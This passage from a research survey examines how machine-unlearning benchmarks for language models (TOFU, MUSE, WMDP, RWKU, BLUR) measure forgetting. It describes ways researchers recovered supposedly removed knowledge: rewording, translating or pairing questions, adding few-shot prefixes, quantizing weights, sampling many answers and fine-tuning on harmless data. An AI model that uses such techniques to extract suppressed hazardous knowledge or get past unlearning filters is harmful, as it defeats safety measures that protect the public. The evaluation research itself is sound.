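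The test also compares truth ratios without matching them by question. If the retrained model has ratios of 0.5 and 1.2 on two questions and the unlearned model has 1.2 and 0.5, the test shows no difference between them. But the unlearned model clearly favors the right answer to the second question, and the retrained model does not.

A high forget quality on the largest task, with good model utility, is still some of the best evidence of removal that these benchmarks can provide. It supports the claim that, on 400 questions, the model's preference for the right answers is distributed much as it would be if it had never been trained on the forget set. The result covers only what the model learned in a short fine-tuning run, a setting Maini and colleagues chose because it let them control exactly what the model had seen.

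### MUSE's six criteria

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed *MUSE* to test unlearning on real text and by more than one criterion. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on BBC news articles published after its release, then tried to make it forget a random portion of them totaling 0.8 million tokens. In a second task, a model whose original training did not include the Harry Potter books learns them, then must forget them while keeping what it knows from a fan wiki. Both tasks include a retrained model, fine-tuned without the forget set.

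Three of the six criteria reflect what the owner of the data might want. The model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about it or reveal that the text was in its training data. The other three concern the developer. The model should keep its other knowledge, and the method should still work with larger forget sets and with several unlearning requests in a row.

To test recitation, Lee and colleagues give the model the start of a passage and compare its continuation with the real one. They use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Recall is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the real continuation, and precision is its length divided by the length of the model's continuation. The recitation score is the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. They also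 use ROUGE to score the model's answers to questions that GPT-4 wrote about the forget set and the retain set.

The privacy score uses a membership inference test called Min-K% Prob, which judges how familiar a text is to a model from the tokens that the model found least likely. Let AUC be the probability that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar than a random text that the model has never seen. For a retrained model it should be about 0.5, because both texts are new to it. Privacy leakage is

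$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. The original model's was close to 0 because the articles it had trained on nearly always looked more familiar than those it hadn't, which gives a leakage of almost −100%. A method can also make the forgotten articles look less familiar than articles the model was never trained on. An AUC of 0.98, for example, gives a leakage of about 109%. An outsider could then tell that the articles had been in the training data because they look unusually unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%.

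They tested eight methods. The results for three of them on the news articles show how the scores can conflict:

| Model | Recitation | Forget questions | Privacy leakage | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, also training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
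| NPO, penalising changed predictions on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

Gradient ascent with training on the retain set looks best on the forget questions alone, where its score of 31.0 is very close to the retrained model's 33.1. But this model has lost half its score on the retain questions, and the membership test identifies the forgotten articles almost every time. The NPO model keeps more of its knowledge, but its membership test result is nearly the same as the original model's.

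Performance on the retain questions also fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and it tended to fall further with each of four successive requests. The method from *Who's Harry Potter?* also looks less successful here. Lee and colleagues tested a version that leaves the original model's parameters unchanged. They fine-tuned a second copy further on the books, then lowered the probability of any next token to which this copy gave a higher probability than the original did. On questions about the books, this version scored 55.7, compared with 59.4 for the original model and 28.9 for the retrained one.

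A good MUSE result could support several claims, depending on the measure. A low recitation score suggests that the model will not copy out the text when given the beginning, which matters most to a copyright holder. A leakage score near zero suggests that one membership test finds no more trace of the text than it would in a retrained model. Only this privacy formula includes a comparison with the retrained model. As Yoon and colleagues note, MUSE treats lower scores on recitation and the forget questions as better, even if they are below the retrained model's.

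### When a lower score is worse

The retrained model never read the articles, but it could have reached its score of 33.1 on the news questions by guessing some answers correctly and matching some of the words in others. One question asks what position the MP Stuart McDonald has been appointed to, and the answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". A model that knew McDonald's party might guess "The SNP's new leader", which is wrong but matches three of the answer's four words.

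TOFU shows the same effect. Before any fine-tuning, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 0.36 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers to questions about fictional authors. The answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, so a model can match many of the words without knowing the fact. After fine-tuning on all the authors, it scored 0.98.

A model that replies "I do not know" to every question would score almost zero on both benchmarks. That score beats the retrained model's if lower is better, but it can be worse than no unlearning at all if the goal is to match the retrained model. On the MUSE news questions, for example, the original model scores 30.8 points above the retrained model, while a score of zero is 33.1 points below it. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* similarly reports that, on TOFU's two larger tasks, the methods whose overlap scores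 fell far below the retrained model's were mostly producing nonsense.

For a claim of suppression, however, a lower score can be better. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop discussing them may prefer a refusal to a guess, especially a correct one.

### WMDP and the 25% line

WMDP uses a fixed point of comparison, chance accuracy, instead of a retrained model. Li and colleagues wrote four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The model's answer is the option letter to which it assigns the highest probability, and its score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. A model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%.

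The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as an early step towards it or one component of a weapon, because publishing truly dangerous questions would have helped attackers. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li and colleagues also kept private 122 biology questions that were more sensitive than the public ones, to test whether the public questions were good substitutes. Two models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning.

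Li and colleagues supply biology papers and computer code on related subjects as the text to forget, and do not let unlearning methods train on the benchmark questions. They check for damage to other abilities with MMLU, a general knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a conversation test. CUT, an early method of theirs, lowered the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. They did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would be worth the loss of general ability.

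To read these figures, it helps to correct for guessing. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its expected accuracy is

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}.$$

By this rough estimate, Zephyr could answer 54% of the biology questions without guessing before unlearning and about 6% afterwards. A model that was always wrong would need information about the right answers to avoid them, so an accuracy far below 25% would not be a better result than one near 25%.

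Accuracy near 25%, with little loss elsewhere, could support the claim that a model is much less able to answer questions on these subjects in this format. It cannot support a claim about particular training documents, because the benchmark includes neither a list of them nor a model retrained without them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy alone does not show whether the knowledge is gone, since a model may know more than its answers reveal. They looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to predict the right answers from the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. A high score does not show that a model can produce a working plan, since it may know many of the facts and still be unable to combine them.

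### RWKU and famous people

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) asks models to forget 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, and supplies only each person's name and a short description. Researchers get no forget set of training documents and no retained data, because someone who wants to remove facts about a real person from a released model would rarely have either. Jin and colleagues suggest running an unlearning method on text that the model itself writes about the person.

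The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the people to be forgotten: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences from Wikipedia, 2,879 ordinary questions, and 6,984 questions designed to get around a refusal, for example by asking in another language or telling the model to play a historian. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could answer. The score is ROUGE-L recall, and lower is better.

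Another 11,379 questions cover closely related facts that the model should keep. If the target is Stephen King, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still answer correctly when asked who plays Jack Torrance in the film. This gives the request to "forget Stephen King" a definite meaning, but the designers chose that meaning.

Using several types of question can reveal knowledge that one type would miss. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 to say that it did not know the answers to questions about a person. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, which would have looked like a success if the benchmark had included only those questions. But its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to refuse questions, but it could still supply most of the same kind of facts when the prompt was not phrased as a question.

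Jin and colleagues got the lowest overall forget score on Llama 3 without changing the model. They instructed it to behave as if it had forgotten the person, and its average score across all the forget questions fell from 79.6 to 12.8. The best method that altered the parameters, a version of NPO, reached 26.2. The instruction also cut the score on related facts from 90.7 to 55.7. The instruction worked much less well on Phi-3, a smaller model, where the forget score fell only from 51.8 to 36.0.

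A low RWKU score could therefore support a claim that a system rarely reveals facts about a person, even to users who try some common tricks. For Llama 3, that claim would hold only while the instruction was in place. A low score is not evidence that the facts were removed from the model, because the model with the best result had the same parameters as the original.

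## Changing the questions slightly

On RWKU, a model that refused ordinary questions about a person could still complete sentences about them. Other researchers have looked for the same weakness by changing a benchmark's questions, but not their subject, in ways that should make no difference. Thaker and colleagues ran the best-known such tests, using only changes that might appear in an ordinary user's questions.

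### Asking about two authors at once

Every TOFU question concerns one invented author, who belongs to either the forget set or the retain set. Thaker and colleagues joined questions in pairs, so that each prompt asked about one author from each set. One prompt asked who was born in Astana on a certain day in 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should forget) and who was born in Accra on a certain day in 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should remember). The retrained model behaved as it should, but two unlearned models did not:

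| Model | Forgotten author | Retained author |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Gives no name, only a made-up genre | Correct name |
| Trained to refuse | "I'm not sure I can help with that." | Covered by the same refusal |
| ECO | Correct name | Correct name |

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECO, an inference-time method. A classifier first checks whether a prompt concerns material to forget. If so, the system garbles the numbers that represent the prompt's words before the language model processes them. In this example, the classifier let the whole prompt through, and the model gave the name it was supposed to forget.

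Thaker and colleagues then ran the test on TOFU's largest forget set. They asked each retained question alone and then alongside a forgotten one, and scored only the answer to the retained question. The refusal-trained model and ECO did well on single questions but much worse on pairs, mostly because they treated the whole prompt as forgotten and refused to answer. Gradient ascent, which had looked like the weakest of the three on single questions, scored about the same in both settings.

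### A wrong option that should not matter

WMDP papers use MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check that unlearning has not damaged other abilities. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology text used for unlearning. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct.

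After this change, RMU's accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU and by nearly 30 points in college biology, which left it close to guessing. A version of RMU trained further to make it more robust did worse than guessing in every subject tested. RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, which may explain these results, since a single term from that text could be enough to disrupt the rest of the question.

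Reordering the options or rewording a question can change any language model's score, so a drop on the altered questions might have nothing to do with unlearning. Thaker and colleagues checked this by giving the same questions to the model before unlearning. Its accuracy generally rose, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out, so the weakness came from RMU. They also point out that this sensitivity mostly makes scores noisy, while their changes shift scores in a predictable direction. If the aim is privacy, one rewording that reveals the information is already a violation.

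The control does not show that every unlearning method has this weakness. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with more methods and a list of keywords instead of a single term. In one algebra question, for example, "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme, replaced a wrong numerical answer choice. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. The scores for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points and sometimes rose. SCRUB trains a model to depart from the original on the forget set and match it elsewhere. Hu and colleagues suggest that these three methods lower the probability of the hazardous terms, so the model is less likely to choose them.

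### Passing by telling the two sets apart

Thaker and colleagues trace these failures to the benchmarks' shared design, in which each question belongs entirely to the forget set or entirely to the retain set. A method can score well on both by detecting which set a question came from and responding accordingly, without changing what the model knows. Real questions are harder to classify. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. This is a harmless medical question, but botulinum toxin is also a potential bioweapon.

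To show how little a method needs to do well on TOFU, Thaker and colleagues built a filter that leaves the model unchanged. It searches the question and the answer for the full name of any author to be forgotten, and replaces the answer with a fixed apology if it finds one. The filter blocked every forget-set question in the two smaller tasks and 99.7% in the largest, where it missed one question-answer pair that contained only the author's surname. It never blocked a question about a retained author, a real author or a general fact. It would fail easily outside the benchmark. For example, someone could ask what the father of the author born in Astana did for a living, and neither the question nor the answer would need to contain the author's name.

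These figures count refusals rather than measuring forget quality, which is TOFU's own comparison with a retrained model. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed apology does not match what a retrained model would output. Forget quality is computed from the truth ratio, which is undefined for the filter because the filter gives zero probability to every answer, right or wrong, that contains a forgotten name. The result is therefore mainly a warning about papers that treat a failure to answer as forgetting.

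But a more elaborate filter can also pass the comparison with a retrained model. Liu and colleagues report that one version of ECO reached a forget quality close to 1 on all three TOFU tasks with no loss of model utility. ECO does not change the language model's parameters, so a high forget quality is evidence of removal only if the questions reached the model unaltered.

ECO's results on WMDP looked just as good. It brought a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy to within two points of guessing in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and left its MMLU score at 58.9%. Thaker and colleagues examined the classifier in the first version of the paper and found that it relied on a line the test software adds to every prompt, "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about", followed by a topic. Many MMLU topics contained the word "college" and the WMDP topics did not, so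 the classifier could sort the questions perfectly without using their content. Without that line, its accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

In a revised version of their paper, Liu and colleagues confirmed that the classifiers had overfitted to the topic line and credited Thaker and co-authors with the discovery. They generated 3,000 practice questions from WMDP's supplied text and trained a new classifier without the line. After further training on deliberately difficult prompts, the WMDP classifier missed 1% of rephrased hazardous questions and 3.5% of those worded to trick it. This fixes the fault, but their tests of unusual prompts do not include pairs of forgotten and retained questions.

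Thaker and colleagues also trained their own classifier. When they trained it on the articles supplied with WMDP, it sorted the benchmark's questions no better than chance, probably because articles look so different from multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The filtered model scored 31.7% in biology, compared with 31.2% for RMU. On MMLU, it scored 54.1% and RMU scored 57.1%. A filter can therefore compete with RMU on this benchmark, but only after its developer has seen questions like those in the test.

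Some papers even report tests on the same questions used in training. Thaker and colleagues found this with PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful prompts, even though it comes with a separate test set. They want benchmarks to include held-out questions in formats that developers have not seen. They do not recommend banning filters, which can work well in practice.

### A benchmark of combined questions

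BLUR turns the paired-question test into a standard benchmark. Five of its six authors also worked on Thaker and colleagues' paper, so it extends that work but does not replicate it independently. BLUR adds combined questions to TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and the Harry Potter task. One such question asks what Harry sees in a magic mirror and then asks about a different fantasy series.

Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to a retained question remained in the unlearned model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Harry Potter task, gradient ascent scored 0.31 when they asked the retained question alone and 0.14 when they combined it with a forgotten one. On RWKU, its score fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The other methods' scores fell similarly, and gradient ascent often matched or beat more recent methods.

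These drops are harder to interpret than the one for "SARS-CoV-2", because Hu and colleagues do not report the same score for the original model on combined questions. In one of their examples, the original model states Euler's theorem quite differently when the question comes second, so it would lose points too. They do report perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to the original model. On the Harry Potter task, combining the questions barely changed the perplexity of the original model's answers. For answers produced after unlearning with SCRUB, it rose from 2.2 to 6.3, which is clear evidence of damage, but with gradient ascent it rose only from 1.8 to 1.9.

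### Multiple choice and free answers

The format of a question can matter as much as its content. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed this early on in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, which tested Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model. The unlearned model's familiarity score was 77% below the original model's, but it did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia questions about the books and only a little worse on questions with two options. Lynch and colleagues had expected this, because answering trivia is a different task from writing text full of Harry Potter terms, which a high familiarity score requires and the unlearning method had trained the model to avoid.

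Changing the format can also reveal the opposite problem, where a model has lost more than it should. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) tested twelve methods on WMDP's biology questions. On multiple choice, the model scored 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU, so both methods seemed to have reduced it to guessing. Fan and colleagues then asked for answers in the model's own words and used another language model to judge whether each one implied the correct answer. The original model succeeded on 70% of questions, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO.

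The models' answers make NPO's 2% less impressive than it looks. Asked about the risk of obtaining virus particles, the NPO model kept repeating "@nate", while the RMU model wrote a nonsensical sentence. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had lowered the scores for all four option letters to a similar level and raised meaningless tokens above them. NPO also did much worse than RMU at following instructions and solving school mathematics problems, neither of which involves biology. A multiple-choice score near 25% can therefore come from a model that still has the knowledge or from one that has lost fluency in general.

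Scores below 25% need care as well. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. They rephrased questions, translated them, or put five solved questions from another subject in front of them, and reported that accuracy could rise more than tenfold. But the unlearned models often gave no usable answer, which counted as wrong. Dividing overall accuracy by accuracy on answered questions gives the share that each model answered. These are the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WMDP biology, with the most successful change for each method:

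| Method and prompt | Correct overall | Answered | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, original question | 3.0% | 5% | 59% |
| LLMU, translated into Hindi | 37.4% | 77% | 49% |
| RMU, original question | 10.8% | 36% | 30% |
| RMU, after five mathematics questions | 21.3% | 70% | 30% |

The LLMU model answered far more questions in Hindi and got about half of them right, which is strong evidence that it still had much of the knowledge. The RMU model's accuracy also doubled, but only because it answered twice as often. Its answers were right 30% of the time in both cases, not far above guessing, so the increase in accuracy is weak evidence that the knowledge remained.

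### Paraphrases

Paraphrasing a question changes it less than putting it in a new format, but it can still turn a good score into a bad one. *TULIP* (2026) used TOFU's rephrased questions and found that forget quality dropped sharply for NPO and SimNPO. Its explanation is that these methods make the answers less likely only after the original questions. The paper's own method, which acts on the model's activations at the layers where the answer first becomes readable, still scored well.

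Some types of paraphrase seem to reveal more than others. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared nine types in English, two at a time, on models unlearned with SimNPO. Questions reworded with a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", made the correct answer more likely than the other type did in 67.6% of their comparisons. For questions with a changed word order, the figure was 41.7%.

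However, the same comparison before unlearning gives 77.7% for modal verbs and 37.6% for word order. The modal-verb questions already made the right answer more likely at that stage, so unlearning did not create their advantage. Thaker and colleagues' control was meant to separate this general brittleness from the effects of unlearning.

Since nobody knows in advance which wording will recover the forgotten content, some papers now report the worst result across several paraphrases. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adopts a method from Singh and colleagues in which a language model grades the answer to each paraphrase from 0 to 1 and the highest grade becomes the score. If four paraphrases get 0.1 and a fifth gets 0.9, the average is 0.26 but the score is 0.9. This suits a privacy claim, which a single leak is enough to refute. The paper describes a low score as certifying that no paraphrase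 recovered the content, but this holds only for the paraphrases tested.

A model may pass every paraphrase test without having forgotten anything. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a system that compares each prompt with the forget set and changes the model's activations when the prompt is close to it. The system got identical results on original and paraphrased TOFU questions. The comparison uses a separate model trained to place paraphrases close together, so it is robust to rewording by design. This makes the system a better filter than a search for names, but it doesn't change the language model's parameters.

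The result also depends on how the model learned the facts. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned some models on a single description of each fact and others on several paraphrases of it. Unlearning consistently worked better on the models trained on paraphrases. TOFU trains models on one wording of each answer, while facts on the web usually appear in many. A TOFU score may therefore be a poor measure of how well a method works on ordinary knowledge, and in this respect it could even be too low.

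### Sentences derived from the forget set

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, moved further from the original wording. They tested sentences that are not in the forget set but that a model can learn from it. To create them, they trained the original model a little more on the forget set and had it rewrite sentences repeatedly. They kept a sentence only if it was fluent, if the extra training had made it clearly more likely, and if the model's internal representation of it was far from those of the forget set.

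They then applied seven metrics to 18 unlearned models, covering three starting models, three forget sets, and both NPO and RMU. In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average score for the derived sentences differed from the forget set's by more than half a standard deviation. The derived sentences looked less forgotten in 68 of these and more forgotten in the other nine. The mismatch was most common for a fantasy novel (38 of 42 comparisons) and least common for toxic comments (17 of 42).

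Jia and colleagues consider whether the fault lies with the unlearning methods rather than the metrics. They argue that a metric for copyright or safety should report the worst case across related text, whatever the cause. They also reject the view that forgetting the listed text is enough, since people who want harmful or copyrighted material removed usually care about what the model learned from it.

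Whether that is right depends on what the developer promised. In an earlier experiment, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel. On a membership inference test, fan fiction that resembled the novel less tended to look less forgotten. But the forget set did not include the fan fiction, so a model retrained without the novel would still have trained on those stories, and the test should detect them in that model too. The result counts against a claim that the model has lost all knowledge of the novel's world, but not against a claim that it matches the retrained model.

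The larger experiment also lacks the control that made the "SARS-CoV-2" result convincing. Jia and colleagues compared the two groups of sentences only in unlearned models. The original model helped write the derived sentences, so it may have assigned them a higher probability than the forget set even before unlearning. Running the same metrics on the models before unlearning would show how much of the gap was already there.

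## Checking whether the knowledge comes back

A model can hold knowledge that none of the test questions brings out, however carefully they are worded. Some tests therefore look for hidden knowledge by asking again after compressing the model or training it a little further, or by sampling many answers. If missing answers return, the knowledge may have been in the model all along, but the answers may also come from luck or from the test itself. This makes the results hard to interpret without running the same test on a model that never saw the data.

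### Rounding the parameters

Developers often compress a finished model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, a process known as quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this routine step can undo unlearning. The simplest version rounds every parameter to the nearest of a series of evenly spaced values. With $N$ bits, the spacing is

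$$\Delta=\frac{w_{\max}}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the size of the largest parameter in the group. If it is 200, the values are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.56 apart with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changed one parameter from 3 to 5. With 4 bits, both numbers round to 0 and the change vanishes. With 8 bits, they become about 3.1 and 4.7, so most of the change survives.

Unlearning usually changes a model's parameters very little, because larger changes damage the model. TOFU, MUSE and RWKU all use learning rates of at most $10^{-5}$ for unlearning, which is a thirtieth of the peak rate used to pretrain Llama 3 8B.

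Zhang and colleagues tested versions of gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE. The methods that also protected the retain set left models with an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after 4-bit compression. Compression to 8 bits changed little. These are some of the recitation scores for the Harry Potter books:

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
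| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, penalising changed predictions on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with the same penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, also training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 |

This result is convincing because rounding did not help the retrained model, which was never trained on the books, to recite them. Simple rounding also uses only the model's own parameters, so it can't add information about the books. Whatever the compressed models recited must therefore still have been in the parameters after unlearning.

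Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The unlearned models that failed at 4 bits would have passed at 8. Zhang and colleagues propose making larger changes, but only in the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten text. Adding this to a version of NPO lowered the model's 4-bit recitation score from 66.0 to 0, but adding it to gradient ascent lowered the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. Larger changes survive rounding whether they remove the knowledge or only suppress it more strongly.

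### Sampling many answers

Most benchmarks make a model choose the likeliest token at every step, so it always gives the same answer. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a user who repeats a question will get different answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the most revealing of $k$ answers. If $S_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how much the $j$-th answer reveals, then

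$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big].$$

If each answer leaks independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ answers is $1-(1-p)^k$. With a 2% chance per answer, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A test that samples only one answer would miss the leak 98% of the time.

In practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 answers to each question. If $c$ of them leak, they estimate leak@$k$ as

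$$1-\binom{200-c}{k}\Big/\binom{200}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain a leak. With four leaks, leak@10 comes to about 19%. Using all the groups gives a steadier estimate than drawing a single group of ten.

The average leak rate across a benchmark does not determine its leak@$k$. If every question leaks 2% of the time, leak@100 is about 87%. If half the questions leak 4% of the time and the others never do, the average is still 2%, but leak@100 is about 49%.

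On TOFU's largest task, Reisizadeh and colleagues counted an answer as a leak if a separate model judged that it implied the true one. These are their results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model with unrestricted sampling:

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
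| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO and is unrelated to the BLUR benchmark. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds to the forget set any that leak information.

They conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. That conclusion is too strong, because the retrained model, which never saw the facts, gave an answer counted as correct to 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. One MUSE question is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. In 64 answers, the retrained model gave the correct number, 669, at least once, and that number is not hard to guess by trying numbers near 666.

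A score that rises with $k$ is therefore not, on its own, evidence of hidden knowledge. NPO's score is 12 points above the retrained model's at 128 answers, which suggests that some knowledge remains. BLUR-NPO's score is below the retrained model's at every $k$. RULE's score is so far below the retrained model's that it is evidence of suppression. RULE also trains on the kind of leak that the metric counts, so its low score needs to be confirmed with a different test.

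Guessing matters even more in multiple-choice tests. Someone who picks one of four options at random will be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that RMU's leakage on WMDP rose with repeated sampling both in this format and when the model answered in its own words and another language model graded it. The second result is better evidence, though it still needs to be compared with guessing.

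Sampling randomness also affects how much a model leaks. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling on TOFU to the likeliest tokens, leakage hardly increased as they sampled more answers. A developer who controls the sampling settings can therefore make a narrower claim than one who releases the model for anyone to run.

### Further training on harmless data

Relearning tests train an unlearned model a little more and check whether the forgotten material returns. The extra training data need not contain that material. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%.

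The BLUR benchmark's designers concluded that such training restores more forgotten material when its subject is closer to that material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) found two problems with the comparison behind this conclusion. The sets of training text differed in size, so models got more updates from some than from others. Scores also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when they were measured. With equal numbers of updates and the best score from each run, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter task, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

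They then tested whether sentence form mattered more than subject. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors. The test questions asked for an author's full name, such as who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date in 1956 (Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti). They retrained the model either on other questions about the same authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born, or on full-name questions about different authors, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

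Training on questions about different authors consistently restored more names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, further training on the same authors restored no names, while a few updates on the other authors' names restored some. This is surprising, because only the questions about the same authors contain the missing names. It is also good evidence of hidden knowledge, since the test requires the exact full name and nobody could work out Al-Kuwaiti's name from Hsiao's.

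According to Yoon, Hong and colleagues, the names return because the answers in the forget set share a template, "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppresses the template more than the name after it. Training on any sentences with the same template restores it, and the name follows. When they rewrote the forget set in varied forms before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps, and the model also kept more of its other knowledge. Varying the forget set removes one cause of the names' return, but there may be others.

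### Facts that cannot be inferred from each other

A relearning test is harder to interpret when its training data overlaps with the test questions. If researchers retrain a model on the facts it was supposed to unlearn and it then answers questions about them correctly, they can't tell whether it had retained the facts or learned them again. Researchers have often measured how quickly the facts return, but that speed is meaningful only when compared with how quickly a model never trained on the facts would learn them.

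Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to avoid this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other year, the unlearned parameters should not be predictably different. With $\theta$ for the trained parameters, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the answer, they require

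$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0,$$

meaning that the parameters carry no information about the answer. Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, so they look for evidence against it.

In one test, researchers choose facts that are independent of each other, so knowing some does not help anyone guess the rest. They split these at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$, and apply the unlearning method to both. Then they train the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. If the model merely learned to suppress this kind of fact, training on $T$ may undo the suppression and bring back the facts in $V$ as well. If the facts in $V$ are gone, training on $T$ should not bring them back, since $T$ contains no information about them.

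Their datasets included the years of historical events, general knowledge subjects, and a version of WMDP without questions that overlapped. They reported a recovery rate:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

For knowledge from the original training of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested: gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, RMU, and training on wrong answers. These figures cover unlearned models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. On the historical dates, RMU's accuracy after retraining stayed high even when the unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%.

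If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a model that only guesses will still have a recovery rate of about 31%, so zero is not the right target. In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model randomly generated birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it forget them. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%, which may be little more than guessing. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can overestimate robustness. This is a problem for TOFU and MUSE, which both teach the model its facts by fine-tuning.

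They also checked whether the test can detect more selective hiding. They built a model that gave some people's birthdays but hid others that were known to be in its parameters. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% before the test and 83% afterwards.

Recovering nothing still doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger expect the test could miss facts hidden separately, each in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't work for general skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts. The strength of the training matters too, since one method designed to resist fine-tuning failed only when they tried a wider range of settings.

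A reader of Roger's post about the paper, titled *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, objected that the test might be too strict, because perfectly removing Harry Potter could leave a hole of a particular shape that a little training would quickly fill. The reply was that this would not be reassuring, since a user might also extract the information from the hole. Deeb and Roger's definition supports this reply, because if the hole's shape determines which facts are missing, the parameters still carry information about them.

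### Newer methods under the same test

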